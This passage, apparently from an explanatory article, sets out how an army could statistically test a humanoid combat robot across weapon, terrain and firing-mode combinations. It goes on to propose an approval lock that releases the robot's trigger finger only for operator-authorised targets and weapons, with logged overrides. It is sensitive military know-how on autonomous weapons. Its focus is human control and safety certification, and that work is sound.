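Even these figures are optimistic. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for that combination from 299 to 473. A robot that fails once in 1,000 uses, ten times better than the standard, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials, so about 23 of the 90 combinations would need longer tests. The 95 per cent confidence also applies to each combination separately. To be 95 per cent confident that all 90 meet the standard, the army would need about 746 failure-free trials of each, or about 67,000 in total.

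By Foundation's figure, teaching a robot a task might take 60 demonstrations, while checking it in one combination would take 300 trials. For some failures, a limit of 1 per cent would be far too lenient. To show that the robot fires after fewer than one in 10,000 refusals, the army would need about 30,000 failure-free trials of that alone.

### When test results carry over

Test results still apply after a change that does not affect what could cause a failure. If the robot detects people through the same cameras whichever weapon it holds, engineers can test once whether it recognises surrendering soldiers and use the result for all six weapons. They would only need to check that a long barrel does not block the view. After a software update, they can replay old recordings and look for changed labels, which takes little effort.

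Recoil is different because its effect depends on the other conditions. A robot might hold a machine gun steady on concrete and fire single shots safely in mud, but fall over when it fires a burst in mud. Testing the gun, the mud and the burst separately would not reveal this.

The army needs far fewer trials if weapon, environment and firing mode each add their own failure rate and do not make one another worse. The total failure rate stays below 1 per cent if each contributes less than a third of 1 per cent. Showing that takes about 900 failure-free trials for each weapon, each environment and each mode, but one trial counts towards all three. The army could run 900 trials with each weapon, spread evenly over the environments and modes, for a total of 5,400.

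Each combination would then get only 60 trials. A combination that failed 2 per cent of the time, twice the limit, would still have about a 30 per cent chance of passing all 60. Engineers could use simulation to look for suspicious combinations and run more real trials on those, but a simulator that represents mud badly may miss the fall.

The cheapest solution is to permit fewer combinations. Cutting the number of weapons from six to two reduces the full programme from 27,000 trials to 9,000. A robot that may use any weapon a human can is the most expensive kind to approve, because testers have to test it with each weapon.

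### Tying approval to the weapon

Engineers could make the robot enforce its own list, so that an approval for the rifle lets it fire only the rifle. The parts of such a system exist elsewhere, but Foundation does not appear to have published such a design for Phantom.

| | In use elsewhere | Proposed for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Combat aircraft identify many modern bombs and missiles through a digital connection | Electronic tags on rifles, magazines and shells, with a camera and the weight in the hand as further checks |
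| Lock | Some nuclear weapons need a code; a pistol on sale in the United States unlocks only for registered users | A lock that opens only for the target, weapon and ammunition the operator approved |
| Log | Warships and aircraft record sensor data and commands | A record of the weapon, ammunition, software version and approval behind each shot |

The best model comes from aircraft, where an American standard for connecting weapons requires a separate electrical signal to confirm consent before the weapon acts on the most dangerous commands. A humanoid could carry a small computer that only checks approvals. The operator's console would send it a coded message with the target, the weapon, the ammunition and an expiry time. If the message matched the tags on the weapon, the computer would release the trigger finger. Without a valid message, the finger would stay locked, even if the robot's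 other software sent a command to fire. Engineers can check such a simple device much more thoroughly than a system that learns.

The difficult part of using old weapons is recognising them and their ammunition. A camera can tell a rifle from a shotgun but cannot see which cartridges are inside. Tagging the ammunition would solve this, but there would be a great deal to tag, which reduces the advantage of using existing stocks.

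The position of the lock also matters. If engineers put it in the rifle, they have to modify every rifle. A lock in the robot's hand works with unmodified rifles but cannot stop one from going off when the robot falls. Most infantry mortars have no trigger to lock. The shell fires when it drops onto a pin at the bottom of the tube, so a robot holding a shell over the tube could launch it if its hand opened after a power failure. The lock would have to keep the hand closed, or stop the robot from holding a shell over the tube until the operator had approved the shot.

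Soldiers will want a way around any lock that fails at a bad moment, such as when mud covers a tag while they are under fire. An override may be justified, but it should require a named person to authorise it, apply to one weapon for a short time and leave a record. Commanders could then see from the logs how often units bypassed the lock and which untested combinations of robot and weapon they were using. If the same combination kept appearing, the army could test and review it, or take the weapon away from the robot.
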